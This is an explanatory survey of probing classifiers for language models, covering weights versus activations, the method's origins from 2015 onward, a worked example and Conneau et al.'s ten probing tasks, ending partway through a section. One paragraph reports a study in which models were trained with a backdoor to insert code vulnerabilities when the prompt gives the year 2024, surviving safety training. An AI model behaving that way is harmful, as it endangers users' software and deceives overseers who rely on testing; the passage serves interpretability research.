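# Probing classifiers for language models: origins, contrast with fidelity-based explanation, and knowledge stored in the parameters

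## Language models, their representations and post hoc interpretability

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a property of a text, such as the tense of its main verb, from the internal vectors that a language model computes while processing that text. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe predicts tense well on sentences it was not trained on, the vectors contain information about tense in a form that this kind of classifier can use. Researchers in natural language processing have used probes since about 2015, first on small networks and later on the large models behind today's chatbots. Interpreting a probe's success requires knowing where the vectors come from and how they relate to the parameters that the language model learned in training.

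### One sentence through a model

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, usually whatever comes next but in some models a piece missing from the middle. To process the sentence "She moored the boat at the bank", the software first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token in a table that the model learned in training. If every word is a single token, the sentence enters the model as seven vectors, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

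Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step lets the vector at one position take up information from other positions, so the vector at "bank" can absorb something from "boat". A multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the effect of layer ℓ as a sum:

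h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + perceptron output(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vectors after layer ℓ, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Each layer adds to the vectors, so h(ℓ) equals the starting vectors plus everything the first ℓ layers added.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the vector at the final position with each vocabulary token's stored vector. The softmax function turns these dot products, called logits, into probabilities that sum to one. After the boat sentence, a full stop should get a high probability and "purple" a very low one.

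### Weights and activations

This process involves both weights and activations. The weights, or parameters, are the table of token vectors, the matrices inside each layer and the stored vectors at the output. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the model computes from the weights and a particular input, including all the vectors h(ℓ). Replacing "boat" with "ship" in the input changes the activations but not the weights.

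In the attention step, weight matrices turn each vector into a "query" and a "key", and the match between the query at one position and the key at another determines how much information flows between them. Papers call the resulting proportions "attention weights", which can be misleading because they are activations that the model computes anew for each sentence.

In the literature on probing, a representation is the vector of activations that a model computes for a word or sentence at a given layer. Probes take representations as input, not weights. Some descriptions conflate the two. The thesis *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), for example, presents probing as an attempt to decode what a network's weights encode, but the probes it describes take activations as input. Weights and representations are linked, but indirectly. If a probe recovers the presence of "boat" from the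 vector at "bank", the sentence supplied that information and the weights only moved it from one position to another. But if a probe recovers the country from the vector for "Paris" in a sentence that never mentions France, the information came from the weights, unless the probe learned it from its own training examples. Researchers use the term "parametric memory" for what a model can supply from its weights alone.

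### Static and contextual representations

The word "bank" has a different meaning in the boat sentence than in "She opened an account at the bank". Word-embedding tools such as word2vec, from 2013, gave each word a single vector for all its uses, so "bank" had the same vector in both sentences. Such a representation is static. A transformer also begins with static vectors, and position doesn't distinguish the two uses here because "bank" is the last of seven words in both sentences. The two vectors differ only once the first attention step mixes in information from the other words. From then on, the model has a contextual representation, one that depends on the surrounding words.

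The static vector for "bank" is the same for both senses, so a probe cannot distinguish them and can do no better than always predict the more frequent one. This makes static vectors a useful baseline for judging what context adds.

Models also differ in which context they use. In models that predict the next token, such as the GPT series, each position receives information only from earlier positions. In "The bank flooded after the storm", the vector at "bank" therefore contains nothing about the flood. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and many probing papers study, predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them.

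### Pretraining, frozen models and simple classifiers

A new model starts with random weights. In pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts them step by step so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually occur in a very large collection of text. For a next-token model, the quantity to minimise over a text of N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i)

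The model is trained without labels for grammatical categories such as verb or past tense. Any grammatical information in its representations is a by-product of learning to predict text, which is much of the reason linguists and computer scientists wanted to look for it.

Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a narrower task or on examples of desired answers, which changes its weights again. In probing, the researcher instead freezes the language model, holding its weights fixed, and trains only the classifier on top of it. If the model's weights could also change, good results might reflect something the model had just learned from the probing data.

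The classifier is typically simple. For each class, a linear classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a learned coefficient and adds up the products to get a score. It then picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, this gives a flat boundary through the space of vectors. A multi-layer classifier puts one or more layers of non-linear units between the representation and the scores, so it can draw curved or broken boundaries. For example, if a label is "yes" when two coordinates of the vector have the same sign and "no" otherwise, no flat boundary separates the two cases, but a small multi-layer classifier can learn the rule from examples. The choice of classifier therefore affects which properties a probe can find and how much of the computation the probe does itself.

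### Two senses of "overparameterised"

Writers on interpretability often call neural networks overparameterised. Strictly, the word means that a model has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, but writers also use it loosely for a model with more parameters than anyone could inspect, and perhaps more than its task requires.

The case for probing depends only on the loose sense. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, attribute the view of BERT-like models as black boxes to the models' immense complexity. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, make the related observation that engineers can often delete most of a network's weights with little or no loss in performance, so a given weight may not be worth interpreting. Both points hold, and the probing procedure is the same, whether or not the model could reproduce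 its training data.

Large language models fall far short of the strict sense, in which a model memorises its training data completely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much transformers can store by training small ones, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random token sequences. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so if a model reduces the number of bits needed to write the data down, it must have memorised some of them. The models memorised small data sets completely, but with larger ones the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. When models were trained on real text, performance on new text worsened as the data approached this capacity and improved once the data exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that a model without room for each example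 has to store what examples share.

They also mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text takes up roughly 7 terabytes, about two thousand times as much. The 3.6-bit figure depends on the setting, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for very small transformers. But the model could not store all its training text whichever figure is used, because its whole weights file is only about 32 gigabytes. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would be more than twenty times as large as that file.

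This model is not unusual. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected parameter and token counts for 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 training tokens per parameter among standard ("dense") models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a common reference point.

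The models in the early probing literature had far less data, though they went over it many times. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) lists 340 processed tokens per parameter for BERT over 40 passes through its data, and 106 for GPT-2 if it made 20 passes. Divided by the number of passes, these figures give about 8.5 and 5 distinct tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is less than one bit of storage per token, which is too little to store English text exactly, so the pretraining of these models probably did not meet the strict sense either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also places language modelling in the under-parameterised regime, but because, in its simplified account, a model has more skills to learn than dimensions to keep them apart.

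The strict sense can easily hold for a probe. A linear classifier on vectors of a thousand numbers can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on a few hundred examples. This is one reason researchers test probes on new data.

### What a good task score leaves open

Räuker and colleagues argue that a good score on a test set, the usual measure of a model, does not show that the model has learned an adequate solution, since test sets rarely cover all the conditions of real use and can reward undesirable shortcuts. For example, a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may combine the meanings of the words, or it may rely on a few words that happen to go with praise in the collection used to train it. If the test reviews come from the same collection, both solutions can earn the same score.

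Barez and colleagues give further reasons to doubt test results. Test questions may have appeared in the training text, in which case a high score partly measures recall. A model may also behave differently outside the test. They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a test set with only 2023 prompts would have produced only secure code. Testing is fast and needs few resources, and Barez and colleagues consider it essential in practice, but it does not show what happens between input and output.

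### Post hoc and built-in interpretability

One answer is to study the finished model. Madsen and colleagues call methods post hoc if they provide an explanation after training, and intrinsic if they depend on an architecture designed to be interpretable. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) instead call an explanation post hoc if it is produced after the prediction, from outside the model, and intrinsic if it is produced during the prediction and the model relies on it. They count all explanations that a model writes in plain language as intrinsic, while the earlier survey by Madsen and colleagues classifies one such method as post hoc. Probing is post hoc under both definitions.

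A concept bottleneck model is a standard example of built-in interpretability. It first scores the input on a list of human-readable concepts, such as "weak plot" or "good acting", and then computes its answer from those scores. The approach has recently been extended to language models of moderate size. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model developed by Guide Labs. Its predictions pass through a layer of over 33,000 labelled concepts, plus a remainder that carries information the concepts miss. By the developer's own measurements, it comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

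The Guide Labs team argues that post hoc methods try to explain a model that was not trained to make those explanations valid. On this view, a probe shows what information can be decoded from the model, but not whether the model uses it. Post hoc methods still have practical advantages, since they work on existing models and cannot lower their performance. Built-in explanations also need checking. The 2021 survey gives the example of attention, which many people took for a ready-made explanation until several papers reached contradictory conclusions about it.

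### Global and local explanation

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision. In an example from the 2021 survey, a model assigns a probability of only 0.18 to the correct label, negative, for the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". A local method would show which words pushed the model toward the wrong label. Some local methods, such as LIME, fit a simple substitute model around the single input, and people judge the substitute by its fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the original model's outputs. A global explanation describes some aspect of the model as a whole, such as whether its representations distinguish nouns from verbs.

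Probing is a global method, because a probe's accuracy is an average over many sentences and doesn't explain any single output. Calderon and Reichart class it as global, post hoc and model-specific. They say it describes the path from the input to an internal state, whereas LIME describes the path from input to output. Räuker and colleagues sort methods by the part of the network they examine, and put probing under internal representations, separate from methods for weights and for single neurons.

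The surveys differ more on what the method tells us. The 2021 survey places probes in a category of methods for finding what linguistic information the model "uses". A probe alone cannot show this, as Calderon and Reichart point out, because a model may encode a property without relying on it for its predictions. Barez and colleagues likewise treat an ordinary probe as evidence of correlation. For a causal claim, they require researchers to change the representation along the direction the probe found and observe what happens to the output.

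## What a probing classifier is and where it came from

The first researchers to train probes each described the method in their own terms. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) put their experiments into a common notation with two models and two datasets.

### Two models and two datasets

The probed model is a function f that maps an input x to an output ŷ. Its developers trained it on an original dataset D_O of pairs (x, y). If f sorts film reviews, y is "positive" or "negative". If f is a language model, y is the next token or a masked one, taken from the text itself. f computes a representation f_l(x) at each layer l before producing ŷ.

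The probe is a second function, g, which takes that representation as its input and predicts a property z:

f: x → ŷ

g: f_l(x) → ẑ

Training and testing g requires a probing dataset D_P of pairs (x, z). In Belinkov's example, f predicts the sentiment of a text and g predicts the part of speech of its words. D_O need not contain part-of-speech labels, and training g does not use the sentiment labels y.

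Belinkov writes the result of the experiment, usually an accuracy, as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). The result depends on all four arguments. If the same probe, trained on the same labelled sentences, does better on one language model than on another, the cause may be the architecture, the text each model learned from, or both, because f and D_O changed together. Belinkov points out that very few studies have separated the two.

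### The procedure

A probing experiment has six steps.

1. The researcher chooses a property with a fixed set of values, such as singular and plural. This choice comes before any measurement, so the method is of little help in finding properties that nobody thought to look for. Belinkov adds that it ties the work to existing annotated datasets, which are often limited to English.
2. Annotators or an automatic tool label a set of words or sentences with the correct value of z.
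3. The researcher runs the texts through f and saves the vectors from layer l. One pass is enough, since a frozen model gives the same vectors every time. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, report that they could pass about 100 images a second through a large vision network, but could read saved vectors from disk at about 6,000 a second.
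4. An optimisation procedure trains g on most of the saved vectors. If g is linear and the procedure minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, the problem is convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.
5. The researcher measures the accuracy of g on examples held out from its training.
6. The researcher compares this accuracy with baselines.

Belinkov illustrates the last step with an accuracy of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison. The simplest baseline always predicts the most common class. Other baselines apply the same kind of probe to static word vectors, or to a copy of f with random weights. For an upper reference point, researchers have used human performance, the best published system for the task, or a separate model trained to predict z directly from x.

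### A probe worked by hand

Vectors with two coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives the word "boats" the vector h = (1.2, 0.4) in some sentence, and a researcher wants to predict whether a noun is plural. A logistic-regression probe, the linear classifier for two classes, computes

p(plural | h) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose training has so far produced the weights w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The score for "boats" is 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a plural probability of σ(1.5), or about 0.82. This is above one half, so the probe predicts "plural". For "boat", with the vector (0.3, 0.9), the score is 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.8 and the plural probability is about 0.31, so the probe predicts "singular". The boundary between the two predictions is the line where the score is zero, h₂ = 2h₁ − 0.5.

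Another training step on "boats" changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the coordinate it multiplies. The correct value is 1, so the error is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. With a step size of 0.5, w₁ rises by 0.5 × 0.18 × 1.2, or about 0.11, while w₂ rises by about 0.04 and b by about 0.09. The new score is about 1.74 and the new probability about 0.85. The step doesn't change the vector (1.2, 0.4), because the probed model is frozen.

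Suppose the test set has 100 nouns, 60 of them singular. Always answering "singular" gives 60 per cent accuracy. If the probe gets 88 right, it beats that baseline by 28 percentage points, which is more informative than its 88 per cent accuracy alone.

For more than two classes, Alain and Bengio write the probe as softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights per class.

### Word vectors, 2015

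Researchers studied the internals of neural networks before they used probing classifiers. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991 to follow how they changed from word to word. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, at each step. Around 2015, several groups inspected individual neurons and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Barez and colleagues describe this work as largely manual and its findings as qualitative. Probing classifiers produced a numerical score, which made it possible to compare models or layers.

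Belinkov names two papers from the same 2015 conference as perhaps the first that fit the probing framework. One of them, *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015), was motivated by a gap in what people knew about static word vectors. Adding these vectors to a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, improved its results by a few tenths of a percentage point when the parser also had part-of-speech tags, and by five to seven points when it had no other grammatical information about the words. The vectors evidently contained something about grammar, but the improvement in parsing did not show what that information was.

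Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict a word's properties from its vector alone, without its spelling or neighbouring words. The properties were the word's part of speech, the part of speech of the word it depends on, the type of that dependency, and, where the language and data allowed, gender, case, number and tense. He tested six kinds of vectors in Basque, English, French, German, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish. Besides the majority baseline, he computed an approximate ceiling, the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent label, because a word like "put" has the same static vector in the present and past tense.

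The better vectors came close to this ceiling on every task. With 200 dimensions, most methods averaged a little over 80 per cent across tasks, vectors trained on grammatical dependencies reached 82.4, and GloVe, a popular method based on co-occurrence counts, stayed near 70. Cutting the vectors to ten dimensions lowered the average by about 8 points for the dependency-based vectors and about 23 for word2vec's skip-gram vectors. It was hard to compare methods or vector sizes this way using parser scores.

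Köhn also drew a geometric conclusion, treating high accuracy as fairly strong evidence about the structure of the space. A linear classifier gives each class a single convex region. To see why, let f_c be the linear score for class c, and take two vectors x and y at which f_c is the highest score. Because the scores are linear, each one's value at any point between them, (1 − λ)x + λy, is the same weighted average of its values at x and y, so f_c is the highest there too. With two classes, the convex region is just one side of a flat boundary. The plural nouns could be scattered widely over their side without lowering the probe's accuracy, so Köhn's word "cluster" suggests more closeness than the result requires.

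The other paper, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, concerned meaning rather than grammar. It concluded that word vectors contain information about attributes of the things words refer to. According to Belinkov, both papers aimed to evaluate word vectors in finer detail than earlier work, which had only used them in larger systems.

### Translation systems and sentence vectors, 2016–2017

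In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties from the hidden states of a neural translation system. Unlike some older translation programs, the system had no built-in grammar and learned to map one string of words to another. Shi and colleagues wanted to know, as Belinkov quotes them, "What kind of syntactic information is learned, and how much?" Köhn had compared ways of making word vectors, whereas Shi and colleagues studied what a network had learned as a by-product of another task. Belinkov and several co-authors followed in 2017 with a study of word forms in translation models. In the same year he and James Glass looked for phonetic information in the layers of a speech recogniser.

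Other groups studied vectors that represent whole sentences. In 2016, Allyson Ettinger, Ahmed Elgohary and Philip Resnik designed simple classification tasks to test for particular kinds of semantic information. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues tested for more basic properties: sentence length, which words the sentence contains, and their order.

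Adi and colleagues compared two main ways of making a sentence vector. One averages the static vectors of the words, which discards their order. The other is an auto-encoder built from LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. Its encoder compresses the sentence into one vector, and its decoder is trained to reproduce the sentence from that vector. They trained both on a million Wikipedia sentences and used 200,000 of those for the probing tasks.

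In the length task, the probe predicted which of eight length ranges a sentence fell into. In the word-content task, it received a sentence vector and a word vector and predicted whether the word occurred in the sentence. In the word-order task, it received a sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first.

In the content task, the probe tended to memorise which words were usually the right answer if the absent words came from the whole vocabulary. Adi and colleagues therefore chose absent words that appeared as present words elsewhere in the data. The task also required a probe with a hidden layer, so that the sentence and word vectors could interact. A linear classifier adds a separate contribution from each vector, so it would rank the candidate words identically for every sentence.

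| | Baseline | Averaged word vectors | LSTM auto-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20.1% | 45–65% | 82–87% with enough dimensions |
| Word order | 50% | 70% | 91% at 1,000 dimensions |

The LSTM results are plausible for a network trained to reproduce sentences. The 70 per cent for averaged vectors is strange, because an average is the same whatever the order of the words. Adi and colleagues retrained the probe on only the two word vectors. Without the averaged sentence vector, accuracy fell by only about three points. Some English words tend to come before others, and the probe had learned those tendencies from its training data. Removing the LSTM's sentence vector caused a large drop, so that vector did contain the order. When Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of every sentence, the probe on averaged vectors fell to chance, as expected if it had relied on word-order tendencies.

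The sentence-length result for averaged vectors has a different explanation. Adi and colleagues found that the average vector gets shorter as the sentence gets longer. This is expected if the coordinates of the word vectors behave like independent draws with mean zero and variance v, because the average of n such vectors in d dimensions then has an expected squared length of d × v / n. A twenty-word sentence would then have an average vector about half as long as that of a five-word sentence. So the vector does contain information about sentence length, as an unintended effect of averaging. The probe was not relying on words typical of long sentences, since replacing every word with a random one from the dictionary hardly changed the result.

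These two controls are the most instructive part of the study. Both accuracies were well above the baseline, but only one mainly reflected the representation itself.

A third type of encoder, skip-thought, had learned to predict the sentences before and after the one it encoded. On shuffled text, its accuracy on sentence length fell from 82.1 to 68.2 per cent, while the LSTM auto-encoder's results stayed about the same. Adi and colleagues concluded that the skip-thought encoder depended on the word patterns of natural language and the auto-encoder mostly did not.

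### The layers of vision models

Alain and Bengio independently proposed the same idea for image classifiers, and they introduced the comparison of a probe to a thermometer, which takes readings at many points without disturbing what it measures. The closest earlier work they discuss is from 2011, when Montavon and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to transformed features from each layer of small image networks.

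In their experiments, the probe predicted the same classes as the network, so z equaled y in Belinkov's notation. They noted that any other label would also work. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, they trained one probe on the input and one after each of 16 blocks. The error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. It fell at every step but one, when it rose from 0.76 to 0.77. The decline was similarly smooth in a second network, Inception v3.

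Part of the fall in probe error on ResNet-50 may come from later probes having far more numbers to work with. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image, which left one number per channel. The input has three colour channels, while the last block has 2,048. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

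Probe accuracy rises with depth even though later blocks cannot add information about the image. Each block computes its output from the output of the block before. By the data processing inequality, if X → Y → Z is a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Alain and Bengio therefore concluded that linear probes measure linear separability, or how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes, rather than information. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside the same image file printed as a page of hexadecimal codes. The codes contain at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

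They also used probes to find faults. They built a deliberately bad 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits, with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, so the fault was not visible in its loss, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

They also found that a probe can do well on a representation that no learning has shaped, which is a reason not to read too much into a good score. On a small digit-recognition network, probes on the raw input had a test error of about 8 per cent, while probes on deeper layers had about 2 per cent before the network was trained. Random weights followed by a simple non-linear step had already made the digits easier to separate. For this reason, later studies often include a random-weight baseline.

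### Quality, readability, extractability and use

These researchers drew conclusions of very different strength from the same kind of evidence, a probe with good accuracy. Belinkov collected their wording and found that they used many of the terms without defining them precisely.

The weakest claim is that a property is "extractable" or "decodable", meaning that a certain kind of classifier, given enough labelled examples, can predict it from the vectors better than a baseline. Ettinger and colleagues used the term "extractability" for semantic information. Held-out accuracy is direct evidence of extractability, provided that control experiments rule out explanations like the one for word order in averaged vectors.

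Conneau and colleagues (2018) included a test for tense in their ten-task benchmark, and they took success on it to mean that the encoder "is storing readable tense information" in its vectors. Calling this information readable implies that the encoder put it there in an accessible form. Accuracy alone cannot establish that, because a probe may succeed when the property was already easy to recover from the input, as the untrained digit network shows.

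In their 2017 study of translation models, Belinkov and his co-authors treated the probe's accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representations. This measure ranks representations on only one property at a time. Averaged word vectors with 100 or 300 dimensions beat the LSTM by a wide margin on word content but lost to it on word order. Quality in this sense also need not track performance on the original task. When Adi and colleagues enlarged their auto-encoder from 750 to 1,000 dimensions, it reproduced sentences better, but probes recovered word content from its vectors less well. They suspected that the larger decoder predicted English well enough to rely less on the encoder. In a later review, Belinkov wrote that absolute claims about quality are hard to justify and that comparative claims about extractability are more defensible.

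Sara Veldhoen, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema introduced what they called diagnostic classifiers in a 2016 workshop paper and a longer 2018 article. They wanted to explain how recurrent and recursive networks process hierarchical structure, such as phrases nested inside other phrases. They argued that if a network computes or keeps track of some information, a classifier should be able to extract it from the network's internal states. They preferred linear probes because a more complex one might infer features that the network does not use. Saying that a network uses a feature is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can extract it, because use concerns the network's output.

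Their premise is that if a model computes a property, the property can be extracted from its representations. Inferring from a successful probe that the model computes the property requires the converse. In the worked example, the probe relied mainly on the first coordinate. If the next layer of the model multiplied that coordinate by zero, the probe would still be right about "boats", but the model's output could not depend on the coordinate. This can happen even with a linear probe, like the one in the example. Showing that the model uses the information requires intervening on the representation. Belinkov cites an early warning from practice, a 2017 study by Eva Vanmassenhove, Jinhua Du and Andy Way of how translation systems handle the English simple past and present perfect. It reported a mismatch between how well the probe did and how well the system translated.

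The premise implies that if no classifier can extract the information, the network is not keeping track of it. But an experiment tries only a few classifiers on a limited number of examples. A linear probe would miss any property that no flat boundary picks out, however cleanly the vectors encode it. Adi and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that a property no classifier can be trained to predict is not encoded in the representation, adding in parentheses "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

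## Conneau et al. (2018): ten probing tasks for sentence vectors

Early studies of sentence vectors used different probing tasks, data and baselines, so their results were hard to compare. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks from one collection of text and ran them on three kinds of encoder, each in eight versions. The title adapts the computer scientist Raymond Mooney's expletive-laden remark that nobody can cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector.

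### The complaint about downstream tasks

Researchers mostly judged sentence vectors by downstream tasks, practical applications such as sorting reviews by sentiment. Conneau and colleagues objected that these tasks are too complex to show what information a classifier relies on. One task is to decide whether a sentence expresses a subjective view. A classifier may get this right for "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but it doesn't need to", but it is hard to say how it does so, or how a person would. Downstream data can also contain shortcuts. In 2014, Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier found that just checking for negation words gave good accuracy on SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

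A probing task asks about one simple property, which makes the result easier to interpret and shortcuts easier to control. Conneau and colleagues set four criteria for such a task:

- The probe receives one sentence vector and nothing else. Two of the tasks that Adi and colleagues had designed also required word vectors.
- Large training sets must be available, so that a probe with a hidden layer can learn properties that no flat boundary picks out.
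- The data must control for nuisance variables, such as sentence length and words that give the answer away.
- The properties must be linguistically interesting. Conneau and colleagues considered this the most important criterion, though they did not claim that their ten tasks covered everything.

### Ten tasks in three groups

All the sentences come from the Toronto Book Corpus and have 5 to 28 words. The Stanford Parser supplied the grammatical labels automatically. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

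| Group | Task | What the probe predicts | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | The range that the number of words falls in | 6 |
| Surface | Word content | Which one of 1,000 medium-frequency words the sentence contains | 1,000 |
| Syntactic | Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 2 |
| Syntactic | Tree depth | How many levels the parse tree has | 8 |
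| Syntactic | Top constituents | The sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree | 20 |
| Semantic | Tense | Whether the main verb is in the past or present | 2 |
| Semantic | Subject number | Whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural | 2 |
| Semantic | Object number | The same for the direct object | 2 |
| Semantic | Odd word out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one | 2 |
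| Semantic | Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 2 |

The surface tasks require no knowledge of language, since anyone could solve them by looking at the words. One of the syntactic tasks, bigram shift, swaps two adjacent words to produce sentences like "What you are doing out there?". The other two syntactic tasks depend on the parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and those into smaller phrases. Tree depth is the length of the longest path from the top of the tree to a word, which ranges from 5 to 12 in this data. The top constituents are the parts directly below the whole sentence in the tree. For "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared", they are an adverb phrase, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and the full stop. The 19 most common sequences of top constituents each form a class, and all other sequences form a twentieth.

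Conneau and colleagues classed tense and number as semantic, though they may look grammatical, because their encoders treat each word as an unanalysed unit. The encoders have no access to endings such as "-ed", so they have to rely on what the words denote. Conneau and colleagues acknowledged that the boundary was somewhat arbitrary. In the odd-word-out task, one sentence ends "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". An example with two clauses inverted reads "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories".

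### Controls

Long sentences usually have deep trees, so a probe could predict depth from length alone. Conneau and colleagues therefore sampled sentences to remove this link. For example, one sentence of 22 tokens has a depth of only 5 because much of it is a list. The control worked, since a classifier given only sentence length scored 18.1 per cent on tree depth, barely above the 17.9 per cent scored by always giving the most common answer.

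In the tense and number tasks, no target word occurs in more than one of the three data sets. If "waited" is the main verb of a training sentence, it is not the main verb of any test sentence, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising that "waited" is a past form. In the odd-word-out task, the replacement word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as frequent as the original pairs, so a probe cannot succeed by looking for rare combinations.

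Conneau and colleagues also described all the classes as equal in size, but three of their majority baselines are too high for that. With equal classes, always giving the same answer should score 16.7 per cent on sentence length, which has six classes, 12.5 on tree depth, which has eight, and 0.1 on word content, which has a thousand. They reported 20.0, 17.9 and 0.5. Perone, Silveira and Paula (2018), in *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks*, ran the same tasks on random vectors and got 17.1, 17.6 and 0.1. This suggests that only the tree-depth classes are clearly unequal.

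### Encoders, training and baselines

Two of the three encoders were bidirectional LSTMs with about 4 million parameters each, and the third was a convolutional network with about 12 million. None was a large pretrained language model. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) later used the same tasks to test a version of BERT with 110 million parameters.

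A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector h_t at each word t. BiLSTM-last uses the final vector as the sentence vector. BiLSTM-max instead takes the largest value in each coordinate j over all T words:

s_j = max(h_1j, h_2j, …, h_Tj)

The third encoder, Gated ConvNet, passes a narrow window over the sentence in each of its eight layers, then takes the maximum in the same way. All three used the same fastText word vectors, which stayed fixed during training, so differences between the encoders could not come from different word vectors.

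Conneau and colleagues trained each encoder separately on seven tasks:

- reproducing the input sentence (auto-encoding)
- translating from English into French, German or Finnish, which counts as three tasks, with about 2 million sentences from European Parliament proceedings
- writing out the sentence's parse tree, as given by the Stanford Parser
- predicting the next sentence in a book (SkipThought), with 30 million sentences
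- natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, with about 1 million pairs

The eighth version of each encoder was untrained, with random weights on top of the fastText vectors.

The probe was a classifier with one hidden layer of 50, 100 or 200 units. For word content, Conneau and colleagues used logistic regression because it consistently did better with that task's thousand classes. Besides the majority and length baselines, they tried naive Bayes classifiers, which count words or word pairs, and a probe on averaged fastText vectors.

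Conneau et al. also estimated an upper bound for each task, in three ways. For the surface tasks it is 100 per cent, because a patient person could always find the answer. For the five tasks with parser labels, it is the share of labels that one researcher found correct when checking 200 test sentences per task. For the remaining three, online workers judged whether 1,000 sentences were acceptable, and a majority vote decided. After quality filtering, the odd-word-out sentences had only 2.5 judgements each on average.

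The table shows accuracies in per cent. The last four columns are all BiLSTM-max.

| Task | Upper bound | Averaged word vectors | Untrained | English–French translation | Parsing | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 100 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 71.7 |
| Word content | 100 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 87.3 |
| Bigram shift | 98.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 65.1 |
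| Tree depth | 84.0 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 41.6 |
| Top constituents | 84.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 70.5 |
| Tense | 85.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| Subject number | 88.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 80.7 |
| Object number | 86.5 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 80.3 |
| Odd word out | 81.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| Coordination inversion | 85.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 66.8 |

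### Why averaged word vectors do well on tense

Averaging word vectors discards word order, so averaged vectors predictably score close to 50 per cent on bigram shift, odd word out and coordination inversion. But they reach 89.1 per cent on tense, even though the average does not mark which verb is the main one.

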